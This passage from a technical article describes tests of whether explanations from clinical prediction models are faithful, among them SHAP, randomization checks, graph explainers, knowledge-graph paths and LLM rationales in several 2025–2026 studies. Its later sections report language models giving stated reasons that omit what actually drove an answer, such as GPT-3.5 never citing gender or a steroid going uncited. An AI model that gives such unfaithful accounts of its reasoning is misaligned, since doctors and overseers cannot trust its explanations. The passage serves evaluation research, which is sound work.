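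The 2023 preprint *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* shows where the low figures came from. For correctly predicted alerts, the top feature matched the trigger 48% of the time for SHAP on XGBoost, 69% for SHAP on a neural network, and 73% for Deep Taylor decomposition, which traces the network's output back through its layers. But in 37% of the XGBoost cases, SHAP's top feature was an administrative one, such as length of stay, which cannot trigger an alert. When Brankovic and colleagues excluded such cases, all three match rates rose to between 75% and 80%.

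Nearly all of the difference therefore came from how often an administrative feature ranked first. If XGBoost relied on length of stay, SHAP's ranking was faithful and the benchmark counted it as an error. Masking length of stay and rerunning the model would have shown whether it did. The preprint also argues that when explanation methods disagree, at least some of the explanations must be incorrect, but this is true only if the methods measure the same thing.

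### The randomization check

Masking tests an explanation on individual predictions. The randomization check, one of the FDA researchers' four fidelity tests, is cruder and detects methods whose output hardly depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards, and recalculated the explanations at each stage.

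In a second version, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorized them. The network was more than 95% accurate on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. An explanation that looks the same for this network and one trained on the correct labels cannot show how the inputs relate to the outcome.

Guided backpropagation failed the weight-scrambling check because its heatmaps stayed almost the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. The heatmaps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in an image without using a trained model. Plain gradients passed both versions of the check.

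Integrated gradients gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights block by block. After several blocks, its heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird, and its pixel rankings without the signs of the attributions stayed similar to the original ones. With the signs included, the rank correlation with the original explanation fell to zero almost immediately.

Integrated gradients can rank the same features highest even after a model's weights are randomized, because it multiplies the model's response by the input's distance from the baseline, which doesn't depend on the model. This can happen with patient records. In a linear model, each feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline. Suppose a patient's HbA1c is 3 units above the baseline and age is 0.2 units above, on a standardized scale. Trained weights of 0.5 and 0.4 give contributions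 of 1.5 and 0.08. Random weights of −0.3 and 0.6 give −0.9 and 0.12. HbA1c still has the larger contribution in absolute value, although the second model learned nothing. An evaluator who compared only lists of top features might wrongly conclude that the method had failed, so the comparison should use signed scores and several randomizations of the weights.

Passing the check does not show that a method is faithful, because an explanation can depend on the model and still rank the wrong features first. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT's explanations change when the weights are scrambled, yet DeepLIFT did worse than random highlighting in a third of the PyHealth pairs.

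A failure is not always conclusive either, because the result depends on the data and the task, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed. Guided backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Evaluators should therefore run the check on their own model and patient data instead of relying on published results for images.

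Tree-based models have no layers of weights to scramble, but the shuffled-label version of the test still works. The evaluator shuffles the outcomes among the training patients, retrains the model, and explains its predictions for the same test patients. For comparison, changing only the training seed left a corrected overlap of 0.78 in the invented figures for tree-based models. If shuffling the outcomes left the overlap almost as high, the top-five lists would provide little information about what the model had learned from those outcomes.

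## Testing explanations from graph-based models

An evaluator testing a graph-based model can mask the items in a patient's record or the links between them. A model might use a steroid prescription without using the link from that prescription to a later glucose result. An explanatory subgraph includes both items and links, so a faithfulness test has to cover both.

### Patient graphs and knowledge graphs

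Some graphs, like those in the hip replacement study, show a single patient's events in order. Deleting a node from such a graph is easy to interpret because it leaves the record as it would look if nobody had recorded that event.

A medical knowledge graph holds general facts that are the same for every patient. PrimeKG, for example, links diseases, drugs, genes and phenotypes (observable traits). Software connects a patient to the graph by matching items in the patient's record to the graph's nodes. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links each observation to at most one medical concept, so an evaluator can remove that link and leave everything else in place. These links can matter clinically, because in 29.9% of 28,582 intensive-care stays, laboratory results showed an organ problem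 that was missing from the coded diagnoses while the patient was receiving a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for it.

### How software chooses a subgraph

GNNExplainer learns its masks for links and node features in the same way, while the model itself stays fixed. For links, the steps are:

1. Give every link a random starting weight between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply each message that travels along a link by that link's weight, and run the model.
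3. Calculate a loss, which rises if the original prediction becomes less probable and also rises with the total weight of the links.
4. Adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat.

The simplest form of the loss is −log *m*(*G*, *M*) + λ × (sum of the weights in *M*), where *m*(*G*, *M*) is the probability of the original prediction when mask *M* covers graph *G*, and λ sets the size of the penalty on the weights. If the prediction doesn't depend on a link, minimising the loss moves that link's weight towards 0, because lowering the weight reduces the penalty without increasing the first term.

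GNNExplainer favors a subgraph that is sufficient for the prediction. If two links carry the same information, it can drop either one, and which one it drops may depend on the random start.

An attention-based graph model weights the messages from each node's neighbours before combining them, and the explanation reports those attention weights. They show how the model combined the messages at one step, but not how later layers used the result.

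Gradient methods, including integrated gradients, work backwards from the output. Saliency measures how steeply the output responds to a small change in each input, and input × gradient multiplies that slope by the input's value. A related method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the prediction among the nodes of the last layer, then divides each share among the nodes that fed it, and so on back to the inputs.

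Software that explains predictions with a knowledge graph usually searches for a path from a finding to a disease. *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction* (2025) describes a typical method. The method finds the shortest paths of up to five links in PrimeKG, has GPT-4o select five for each disease, and prompts a language model to expand them into written reasoning. Searching for a short path does not test whether a prediction model used it.

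### Fidelity, sparsity and stability

If *G* is the full graph, *S* the explanatory subgraph and *m* the predicted risk, then:

Fidelity+ = *m*(*G*) − *m*(*G* without *S*)

Fidelity− = *m*(*G*) − *m*(*S* alone)

Fidelity+ and Fidelity− are other names for comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap, so a good explanation of a raised risk has a high Fidelity+ and a Fidelity− near zero. Some studies count only whether the predicted class changes. This method would miss most changes in a 30% risk, because a fall to either 25% or 5% leaves it below a 50% cut-off.

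Sparsity is the share of links or nodes that the explanation leaves out. Evaluators need to report it with fidelity, because an explanation that includes the entire graph has a perfect Fidelity− score but doesn't show which parts of the graph mattered to the prediction.

Suppose Model B in the running example gives the patient a risk of 0.31, and the explanation keeps four of the 12 links in her graph. Deleting those four lowers the risk to 0.14, so Fidelity+ is 0.17. Keeping only those four gives a risk of 0.27, so Fidelity− is 0.04. Sparsity is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. If deleting four random links lowered the risk by 0.06 on average, the four links in the explanation would matter much more than most.

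An evaluator who deletes the middle one of three visits from a patient graph also needs to join the visits on either side and add up the days between them. Otherwise the graph splits in two, and the prediction may change because the timeline broke rather than because the deleted visit mattered.

Same-input stability is how closely two runs of an explainer agree when given the same graph and model. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) treat each run's link weights as a vector, scale it to length 1, and calculate stability as 1 minus half the distance between the two scaled vectors. If two links have weights of 0.3 and 0.4 in one run and 0.4 and 0.3 in the next, the scaled vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The distance between them is 0.28, so stability is 0.86.

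This score can make explanations seem more similar than they are. When no weight is negative, two explanations with no links in common still score 0.29, and two long lists of random weights between 0 and 1 score about 0.65.

### Eight explainers compared

Nerini and colleagues used this score to benchmark eight explainers on ten tasks, with about two million explanations in total. The data came from sources such as citations, film ratings and artificial networks, and none of it was medical.

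Their faithfulness score, pertinence, compares deleting links one at a time in the order the explanation ranks them with deleting the same number in random order. The score is the share of steps at which the explanation's order lowers the model's output more, so a random ranking should score about 0.5.

| Link pertinence | Classifying nodes | Estimating node values | Classifying links | Estimating link values |
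|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Input × gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

GNNExplainer's link rankings were barely better than random, yet its link stability was between 0.96 and 0.99, so an evaluator who measured only stability would have missed the problem. GNNExplainer ranked node features much better, with a pertinence of 0.90 on node classification. GraphMask, which learns which messages the model doesn't need, did worst on links. Its scores below 0.5 don't prove that it was worse than random, because the benchmark counts ties as failures.

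Nerini and colleagues attribute GNNExplainer's weakness to its lack of access to the model's internals. This is only partly convincing, because GNNExplainer normally uses the model's gradients to adjust its mask. The test may also be a poor fit, since GNNExplainer looks for links that are enough to preserve the prediction, while pertinence measures the damage from deleting links. A sufficient set can leave out duplicate links that preserve the prediction after the set is deleted. Calculating Fidelity− as well would show how much of the poor result comes from this mismatch.

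They recommend input × gradient for most tasks because it takes less than 0.03 seconds per explanation, compared with roughly one to three seconds for GNNExplainer. The time saved matters for a benchmark of this size but hardly at all for a doctor with one patient. Their more useful advice for a hospital is to measure pertinence again on local data, with 50 to 100 cases for a first look and at least 200 before using the explainer in practice.

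### Models that contradict their own explanations

Some graph models build the explanation into the prediction. They score every link, weaken the low-scoring ones, and predict from the resulting subgraph, which serves as the explanation. If that subgraph held the evidence, feeding it back into the same model should produce the same explanation, but often it doesn't. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how these models score links.

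A link's score depends on the nodes at its two ends, and each node's state includes messages from its neighbours. When the model weakens the surrounding links, those messages change, which can change the score. On an artificial dataset where the researchers knew which links were important, the scores that changed were mainly those of unimportant links. Tai and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a stable signal for some links, while the scores of the others depend on their surroundings.

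A moderate penalty on explanation size removes unimportant links, but a very strong one makes even the important links unstable. In one test, accuracy was about 95% to 97% under weak penalties and fell to 81% under the strongest.

Their remedy is to run the model a second time and reduce the score of any link that moved:

new score = first score × (1 − η × change between runs)

where η sets the strength of the correction, and negative results become 0. With η = 1, a link that scored 0.9 and then 0.4 drops to 0.45, while one that scored 0.8 both times stays at 0.8 and moves ahead of it. The second run adds only 4% to 6% to computing time in practice. Changing the scores also changes the graph from which the model predicts, so an evaluator should check the prediction afterwards. The links that survive still need a deletion test.

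### The Leeds hip replacement study

Hancox and colleagues at the University of Leeds compared four ways of explaining their hip replacement model. They scored each method on 10,486 patient graphs, half of them from people who had a hip replacement within five years. The model's convolutional layer slides a set of learned filters along the patient's history, and each filter responds to a particular pattern of codes and time gaps. The four methods use that layer differently:

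- **Grad-CAM** weights the filters' responses by the gradient of the output and assigns the result to visits. It ignores negative values.
- **Grad-CAM (abs)** does the same but keeps the size of negative values.
- **Fm-act** assigns the filters' responses to visits without using gradients.
- **Edge-act** multiplies the filters by the patient's graph, which gives a score to each link instead of each visit.

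For fm-act and edge-act, the researchers tried the mean across filters, the median, and "max", the single filter whose response differed most between the two patient groups.

The paper uses three measures. Sensitivity is how much the explanation changes after a random edit to the record. The randomized-weight test, a version of the randomization check, adds noise to the model's weights and measures the average change in the explanation, so a score near zero is a bad sign. Sparsity is the share of nodes or links with no influence. The paper's written definition of sparsity describes the opposite, but its scores and discussion fit this meaning. Higher is better on all three measures, although sparsity matters mainly for long records.

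| Method | Sensitivity | Randomized weights | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4.59 | 4.40 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM (abs) | 5.80 | 2.16 | 0.00 |
| Fm-act, mean | 6.05 | 2.25 | 0.00 |
| Fm-act, median | 5.96 | 1.65 | 0.00 |
| Fm-act, max | 6.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Edge-act, mean | 25.00 | 9.82 | 0.53 |
| Edge-act, median | 23.64 | 4.40 | 0.55 |
| Edge-act, max | 23.78 | 15.89 | 0.51 |

Edge-act scored best on every measure, but its lead in sensitivity is hard to interpret because the researchers tested it differently. For edge-act, they changed an existing code and measured the effect on the link leading to it. For the other methods, they added a random code to a visit and measured the effect on that visit. Scores of 25 on one test and 6 on the other therefore don't show that edge-act is four times as sensitive.

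The randomized-weight scores also depend on how each method spreads its percentages, since a method that gives every visit about 1% has little room to change. Comparing versions of the same method is safer. The max version of fm-act changed by only 0.03 on average, compared with 2.25 for the mean version, so its explanations stayed almost the same after the researchers randomized the model's weights.

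Seven clinicians then compared graphs from all four methods for five patients and chose the easiest to read for each. Fm-act won 15 of the 35 votes, while Grad-CAM (abs) got one. The clinicians' most frequent choice was therefore not the best-scoring method. The example graphs published with the study show the max version of fm-act, which hardly responded to the model's weights. If the clinicians voted on that version, they preferred the explanation that depended least on the model.

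The preference may reflect how the explanations were displayed more than the methods that produced them. Clinicians liked coloured nodes better than coloured links, and edge-act coloured the links. Hancox and colleagues suggest showing edge-act's scores on the nodes as a next step, which would separate the effect of the display from that of the method. The group was also small, with seven people, and the researchers did no significance tests.

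Six of the seven clinicians said that the graphs helped them understand the model at least slightly, but only two found them useful for clinical decisions; three were neutral and two called them somewhat useless. Satisfaction fell as the records got longer, and the feedback suggested that the graphs were too crowded for a primary-care appointment. One clinician asked what hypertension had to do with hip replacement, and a faithful explanation should prompt this kind of question.

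The researchers used the median version of edge-act to look for patterns across patients. It identified 13,383 different subgraphs, of which 79% appeared only once. The most frequent subgraph among high-risk patients was a non-opioid painkiller followed by an anti-inflammatory drug. The researchers concluded that prescriptions strongly influence the model.

This is plausible, since people with painful hips take painkillers, but the study's three measures don't establish it. The sensitivity test edits the record and measures how the explanation changes, not how the predicted risk changes. Edge-act uses only the filters and the patient's graph, so it can't show what the model's later layers did with the filters' responses. The study doesn't include the simple experiment of deleting the links edge-act ranks highest, deleting the same number at random, and comparing the two changes in predicted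 risk.

Agreement with medical knowledge isn't enough to show that an explanation is faithful to the model. In *xGNN4MI*, Maurer, Hempel and colleagues (2026) applied GNNExplainer to a model that locates heart attacks from electrocardiograms, using the 12 leads (electrical views of the heart) as nodes. For damage to the front and dividing wall of the heart, GNNExplainer highlighted leads V1 to V3, which matches textbook descriptions. For damage to the lower wall, it also highlighted lead aVR, which is not among the standard signs, but the researchers found a possible clinical reason for that too. They explained only correct predictions, so the results don't show which leads would be highlighted when the model is wrong.

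### Disease pathways and highly connected genes

*Graph-Enhanced Disease Trajectory Discovery and Temporal Endpoint Forecasting*, by Zheng and Tseng, includes the kind of deletion test that the Leeds study lacks. Their model forecasts four conditions (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, stroke, chronic kidney disease and dementia) from hospital diagnoses. For each condition, it retrieves up to 24 "motifs" that match the patient. A motif is a branching pattern of diagnoses, such as one disease leading to a second and then to several possible others. The model ranks the motifs by attention weight, and the top ones serve as the explanation.

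Deleting the motif ranked highest by attention changed the predicted probability by 0.0070 on average, compared with 0.0011 for a random motif. It changed the predicted time to diagnosis by 21.6 days, compared with 7.4. Deleting the top three motifs also had a larger effect than deleting three random ones. The attention ranking therefore reflects something the model uses, but the average change in predicted risk, 0.7 percentage points, is far below the 5-point threshold in the running example. Some deletions raised the prediction and others lowered it, so a highlighted motif can't be read as a reason for higher risk without checking the direction of its effect.

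Another control casts doubt on whether the content of the motifs improves the forecasts. When Zheng and Tseng replaced the motifs with blank tokens that kept only their number and layout, the average timing error rose by 3.5 days, with a confidence interval from 1.3 days better to 8.2 days worse. Using motifs from other patients raised the error by 13.5 days. The improvement may come partly from the number of motifs that match a patient, and a doctor reading the displayed pathway would not guess this.

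Better links in the underlying graph didn't help either. An improved graph network raised the AUROC for predicting unseen links between diseases from 0.50 to 0.75. But when the researchers put its scores into the forecasting model and kept the same motifs, risk predictions showed no clear gain and the timing error rose by 2.1 days. A more accurate graph of how diseases follow one another is useful, but its accuracy doesn't show whether a forecast relied on the graph.

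Highly connected nodes cause a different problem. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognize breast cancer from gene activity in 1,222 samples, using a network of interacting proteins. They then examined how four explanation methods scored well-known cancer genes with many connections, including *TP53* and *BRCA1*.

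Integrated gradients gave these hub genes a score of zero and concentrated importance on their immediate neighbours. Around *ESR1*, the average score was 0.093 one step away and 0.017 two steps away. LRP also gave the hubs a score of zero, but the pattern around them was less sharp. GNNExplainer spread importance outwards, and its scores around *BRCA1* were highest four steps away.

A hub can matter to a disease mainly through the genes it influences, so a faithful explanation might well highlight its neighbours. But the hubs' scores of exactly zero need checking before anyone interprets them biologically, because integrated gradients assigns zero to any input that equals its baseline, however strongly the model would respond to a change in it. Saliency, which doesn't multiply by the input's value, gave *ESR1* a score of 0.040 and *TP53* 0.035. An evaluator should first look at the hubs'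 input values, then mask each hub alone, its neighbours alone, and both together.

Higgins and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial networks with a known cause. When the signal lay in a hub and its neighbours, integrated gradients placed 93% of its total score on the right nodes, against 68% for GNNExplainer. Saliency was best when a single node carried the whole signal. The best explainer for a clinical graph may therefore depend on whether risk comes from one decisive diagnosis or from a cluster of related ones.

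### When a true path played no part

Suppose Model B's explanation shows the path "prednisone → raised blood glucose → type 2 diabetes". Every step is medically correct and the patient does take prednisone, yet the model may not have used the path. It could have predicted diabetes from her HbA1c alone, or from an association between steroid use and diabetes in past patients' data. Clinicians may still prefer a rationale built on such a path, but their preference doesn't show that the model used it.

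The design of some systems makes this likely. *Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts a disease by comparing the patient's description of symptoms with a stored profile of each disease. A language model then writes the explanation from that description and a subgraph retrieved for the patient. The knowledge graph helps shape the disease profiles during training, but the final comparison does not use the patient's subgraph. Deleting the subgraph at that stage would change the explanation but not the prediction.

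The test is to delete the path and run the model again, then put an equally long but irrelevant path in its place and run it once more. For this patient, the replacement could be "ibuprofen → stomach irritation → peptic ulcer". The swap is necessary because deletion also makes the input shorter, and a model may react to that. These invented results show three possible outcomes:

| Predicted risk | Model uses this path | Model reacts to any path | Model ignores the path |
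|---|---|---|---|
| Original path | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Path deleted | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Irrelevant path instead | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

In the last case, the evaluator should also mask the prednisone prescription itself. If the predicted risk falls, the model used the prescription but didn't rely on the path. Knowledge graphs often contain several routes between the same two nodes, so the evaluator should also delete all the short ones together. A language model may already have learned that steroids raise blood glucose, so the evaluator should also replace the path with a false one, such as "prednisone lowers blood glucose", to test whether the model uses the graph at all.

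Du and colleagues ran tests of this kind on questions designed to require both the patient's record and a fact from PrimeKG. The system ranked five candidate answers and put the right one first 57.5% of the time. Deleting the relation that held the answer, or replacing or shuffling the retrieved facts, cut this to between 18.5% and 29.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. The system clearly used the specific facts it retrieved for these questions. But adding general PrimeKG facts to ordinary outcome prediction, such as predicting death, brought no consistent benefit, so a path shown beside that kind of prediction deserves more suspicion.

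Earlier work gives similar reasons for caution. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) showed that drastically altering a knowledge graph need not reduce the performance of models that use it. In *KAT-GNN* (2025), a risk model for health records reached an AUROC of 0.765 with links from a medical ontology and 0.759 with random links. The difference was statistically significant, but the model kept nearly all of its performance without medically meaningful links.

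A path can also change a model's answer for the worse. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) removes nodes, links and sections of a path and checks whether a language model's answer to a medical exam question changes. One question concerned a baby whose lungs were underdeveloped because missing kidneys had led to too little amniotic fluid. With a path through "persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn", the model answered that this was an "association". When the researchers removed that node, the model gave the correct answer, a "sequence", meaning a chain of defects that starts with one cause. The explanation shown to the user described the node as the most important condition for answering the question. The node did influence the answer, but a reader could easily have taken the explanation as support for the wrong one.

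### When the explanation is the calculation

Some systems explain a result by showing the steps that produced it, which avoids using a separate explanation method that could misdescribe those steps. *Integrating Knowledge Graphs and Bayesian Networks* (2025) calculates disease risk with a Bayesian network, in which each link has explicit probabilities that a reader can follow. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026) scores how well a patient's findings match a disease and presents the quantities used to calculate that score as the explanation.

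In *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026) added a layer to this second system that turns its scores for dengue, malaria and influenza into recommendations. Each recommendation comes with a trace, which shows the rule that produced it and the facts that triggered the rule. They planted 450 faults in 90 of these traces, such as a false patient fact or a rule that didn't exist. Their checking software caught all 450 and accepted the 90 unaltered traces.

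Das and colleagues ran a more informative test by changing the facts and checking how the recommendations changed. When they treated partly recorded evidence as missing, the recommended actions changed in 20 of the 90 traces, and 10 recommendations for urgent review disappeared. Replaying the rules reproduced every change. The replay is better evidence of faithfulness than any of the attribution methods can provide, because it accounts for the output exactly.

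The traces cover only part of the system because they begin after the disease scores arrive. Some steps list at most eight findings, and the scores are not probabilities of disease. Das and colleagues claim that a reader can audit the rules, but they do not claim that the rules are clinically correct.

Readable rules can leave out part of how a model makes its predictions. Siachos, Athanasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Graph Convolutional Networks for cardiovascular disease risk prediction*, predicted cardiovascular disease in 560 people with type 2 diabetes using a graph that links similar patients. To explain the predictions, they trained a second model to imitate the graph model using if-then rules about cholesterol, age and other features. The second model accounted for 92.5% of the variation in the graph model's predictions. But its rules mention only the patient's own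 features, while the graph model also draws on similar patients. An evaluator could remove one patient's links to the others and run the graph model again. If the predicted risk changed, the rules would have left out part of the reason for the original prediction.

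## Testing whether a language model's stated reasons drive its prediction

A language model can explain a risk prediction with reasons that are all true of the patient but did not influence the prediction. An evaluator can compare the rationale with the record, change the record and run the model again, or plant a cue and see whether the rationale mentions it. Comparing the rationale with the record needs no further runs of the model, while the most thorough test needs hundreds per patient. The figures below are for Model C in the running example. The masking test used 20 random sets, and the concept test used 50 sampled answers per version of the record.

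| Test | Extra runs per patient | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check cited values against the record | 0 | The model copied the record accurately | Whether those values affected the prediction |
| Mask cited evidence and random evidence | 22 | The cited values matter more than average ones | Whether the rationale left out something just as important |
| Change one concept at a time | About 450 | The rationale cites the concepts that affect the prediction | The joint effect of related concepts |
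| Plant a hint | 2 | The rationale discloses this one influence | Whether the other reasons are faithful |

### Checking citations against the record

A citation check compares each cited item, date and value with the patient's chart. Software can do this for every patient, as it did in Palacios and colleagues' October 2026 audit of Cedar, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They checked 70,246 cited values across 1,600 predictions for young people with type 2 diabetes and 890 for those with type 1. Four values did not match the chart, all in the type 2 group.

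Cedar therefore invented almost nothing, which matters because a doctor can't assess a reason based on a number that isn't in the chart. But the chart can be wrong. In a separate review of 82 cases, Palacios and colleagues found four in which Cedar reasoned from a physiologically impossible level of C-peptide, a marker of insulin production. Such a value passes a citation check as long as it matches the record.

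Accurate citations also don't show that the cited values drove the prediction. A program that gave every patient a 30% risk and then copied five values from the chart would pass a citation check with no errors. Cedar writes its probability before its table of evidence, and a language model generates text in order, so the table can't have influenced the probability. The values in the record may still have influenced the probability, but only a test that changes the record can show whether they did.

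The check also doesn't help identify wrong predictions. Palacios and colleagues tried withholding the 20% of predictions with the most failed citations. So few citations failed that the choice of which predictions to withhold was almost arbitrary, and for type 2 diabetes the AUROC was higher among the withheld predictions (0.831) than among the rest (0.758). When they ran Cedar on adult intensive-care records, at least 99.8% of its citations were accurate, but its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.073 lower than that of XGBoost, one of the trained models.

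A stricter version of the check also tests whether each reason follows from the evidence it cites. *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a system that chooses the evidence before it writes any text. A trained model searches the patient's notes and diagnosis codes for passages that help predict the outcome, estimates the risk, and ranks the passages by integrated gradients. A language model then writes a reason for each of the top passages, with an exact quotation and a reference to the source note.

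In the first stage of the check, software confirms that each reference exists and that each quotation appears in the note. In the second, GPT-4o reads the rationale without the record and judges whether each reason follows from its quotation and adds no other facts. GPT-4o therefore doesn't have to search the whole record, which averaged more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in two of the three datasets.

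A rationale passes only if it meets all 22 criteria. Between 27% and 68% of EviGen's rationales passed, depending on the language model and the outcome. When the same language models worked from the full record, between 0.4% and 33% of their rationales passed. This scoring is strict, because a rationale with a 98% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 22 only 64% of the time if the criteria were independent.

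Much of EviGen's advantage came from requiring the language model to write from a ranked list of evidence. In an experiment on predicting death within a year, this raised the pass rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, and choosing better passages added another 3 to 12. Li and colleagues use the pass rate to measure faithfulness, by which they mean that the record supports the text. Neither selecting the passages nor writing from them tests whether the quoted passages affected the predicted risk.

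### Masking the cited evidence

To test whether a language model's stated reasons drive its prediction, the evaluator marks the cited values as "unknown" and runs the model again. Palacios and colleagues did this for up to 10 patients per outcome, or 110 predictions in all. When they instead kept only the cited values, the predicted probability changed by 0.05 on average. They report this as a sufficiency of 0.95, where higher is better.

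In the type 2 group, masking the ten citations that Cedar ranked highest changed the probability by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for masking ten random values. The random sets could include cited values, which if anything narrows the gap. This is good evidence that Cedar's predictions depended on its top citations as a group.

The evidence that individual citations drive the prediction is much weaker. Masking a single citation moved the probability by 0.10 or more only 8% of the time for type 2 diabetes and 5% for type 1, and the median change was about 0.01. Palacios and colleagues conclude that each prediction depends on many clues that support one another, much as a clinician's judgment does. Repeated measurements could produce the same pattern, because hiding body-mass index at one visit would leave the values from the other two visits. Masking all three measurements together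 would help distinguish between these explanations.

The audit also lacks a control for its sufficiency result. Cedar cites about 30 values per case, which can be a large share of a sparse record, and keeping 30 random values might have preserved the prediction nearly as well. The audit measured the size of each change but not its direction, so a value cited as raising the probability would count as influential even if removing it raised the probability.

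The review of 82 cases, about half of them errors, suggests that Cedar often just predicted that the outcome would stay as it was. Cedar usually ranked the outcome's earlier state at or near the top of its evidence, and its prediction repeated that state in 64 of the 70 cases where the researchers could recover it. It did so about as often when the patient's condition was about to change as when it was stable. A doctor reading a list of 30 reasons might not realize how much the prediction depended on whether the patient had the condition at the last visit.

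In June 2026, Jang and colleagues ran a masking test on TRIAGE, a model that writes its reasons before giving a risk. They had trained it from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write one rationale for survival and another for death, then answer immediately. A stronger language model wrote the training examples after being told to assume each outcome in turn, so TRIAGE may have learned what a good argument for each outcome looks like without learning to report what drives its own answer.

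For 1,000 patients, the researchers chose a random share of the sentences in the rationale for the predicted outcome. GPT-5.1 identified the measurements cited in those sentences. The researchers then erased those measurements from the record and ran TRIAGE again. As a control, they erased the same number of values at random.

Random erasure hardly affected the predictions. Erasing cited measurements changed them more as the share of sentences rose. When the researchers erased everything the rationale cited, agreement with the original predictions fell below chance. Patients whom TRIAGE had predicted would die then tended to receive lower risks than those it had predicted would survive. Unlike Cedar's audit, this result covers the direction of the change as well as its size. The evaluator could extend the test by erasing the evidence in the opposing rationale, which should move the risk in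 the other direction.

Random values are a lenient comparison, though, because rationales tend to cite abnormal results and many measurements in intensive care are routine. The cited values would probably affect the prediction more than random ones even if the model had picked them from general medical knowledge. A harder test would compare the effect of erasing the cited values with that of erasing abnormal values the rationale left out.

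The researchers also erased the evidence for half of the sentences in TRIAGE's rationales and had it write new ones. GPT-5.1 rated whether each original sentence remained in the new rationale, from 1 (retained) to 5 (absent). Sentences that had lost their evidence averaged 4.63, and the others averaged 1.86. The rationales clearly depend on the record, and only 1.3% cited something that wasn't in it. But a model could pass this test even if its rationales were unconnected to its predictions.

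In their March 2026 study of medical exam questions, Afolabi and colleagues masked words instead of measurements. The models supported each reasoning step with a short quotation from the question, and the researchers deleted a step by redacting its quotation. The answer changed for only 10% to 12% of steps, and the researchers take this as a sign that the stated reasoning often did not drive the answer.

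One of the researchers' examples suggests another reason for the low figure. The question describes a baby boy with silver hair and "recurrent bacterial infections". The researchers redacted the quoted phrase, but the next sentence still mentioned his hospital stays for bacterial infections. A model could rely on the infections, accurately give them as its reason, and still produce the same answer after the redaction. Exam questions often contain several clues to one diagnosis, so a low rate of changed answers is weak evidence of unfaithfulness.

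Afolabi and colleagues also argue that redaction corrected answers more often than it made them wrong. For GPT-5, redacting a step corrected 31% of wrong answers and made 5% of right answers wrong. But GPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers, so per 100 questions, redacting a step corrected about 2.5 answers and made about 4.6 wrong. A model is also likely to be less certain of the answers it gets wrong, so those answers would be easier to change whether or not its reasoning was faithful.

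### Changing one concept at a time

Marking a value as "unknown" can itself affect the prediction, because a language model may treat a missing test as a sign that no doctor thought it necessary. Replacing the value with a realistic alternative avoids this problem.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with two candidates for a nursing job. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited the candidates' ages, traits and skills. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, GPT-3.5 preferred the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender in either version.

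Their method turns this comparison into a score:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and suggests plausible alternatives for each.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed and everything else the same.
3. The evaluator runs the model under test 50 times on the original and on each rewritten version.
4. The shift in the answers gives the effect of each concept.
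5. The second language model counts how often the explanations cite each concept as an influence.
6. The correlation between the effects and the citation rates is the faithfulness score, where 1 is best.

For step 4, Matton and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible answer, the evaluator multiplies the new probability by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then adds up the results. If changing a concept lowers the probability of "yes" from 30% to 10%, the effect is 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.3) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.12. An effect of 0 means the probabilities didn't change. For a risk prediction, the evaluator can use the change in the predicted risk instead.

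Suppose the test produced these results for five of the eight units in the running example:

| Evidence unit | Change to the record | Fall in Model C's predicted risk | Rationales citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | 6.2% becomes 5.3% | 12 points | 100% |
| Steroid prescription | Prednisone becomes none | 7 points | 0% |
| Body-mass index | 33 becomes 24 | 5 points | 80% |
| Age | 52 becomes 35 | 3 points | 70% |
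| Family history | Mother's diabetes becomes none | 1 point | 90% |

The correlation is −0.01, so overall the rationales don't show which factors affect the prediction. For HbA1c, body-mass index and age alone, however, the correlation is 0.99. The low overall score comes from the steroid prescription, which affects the prediction but never appears in a rationale, and from family history, which appears in most rationales but hardly affects the prediction. Matton and colleagues argue that such patterns are at least as useful as the score. Here they are more useful, because a doctor who knew about them could check for steroids separately and give less weight to what the model writes about family history.

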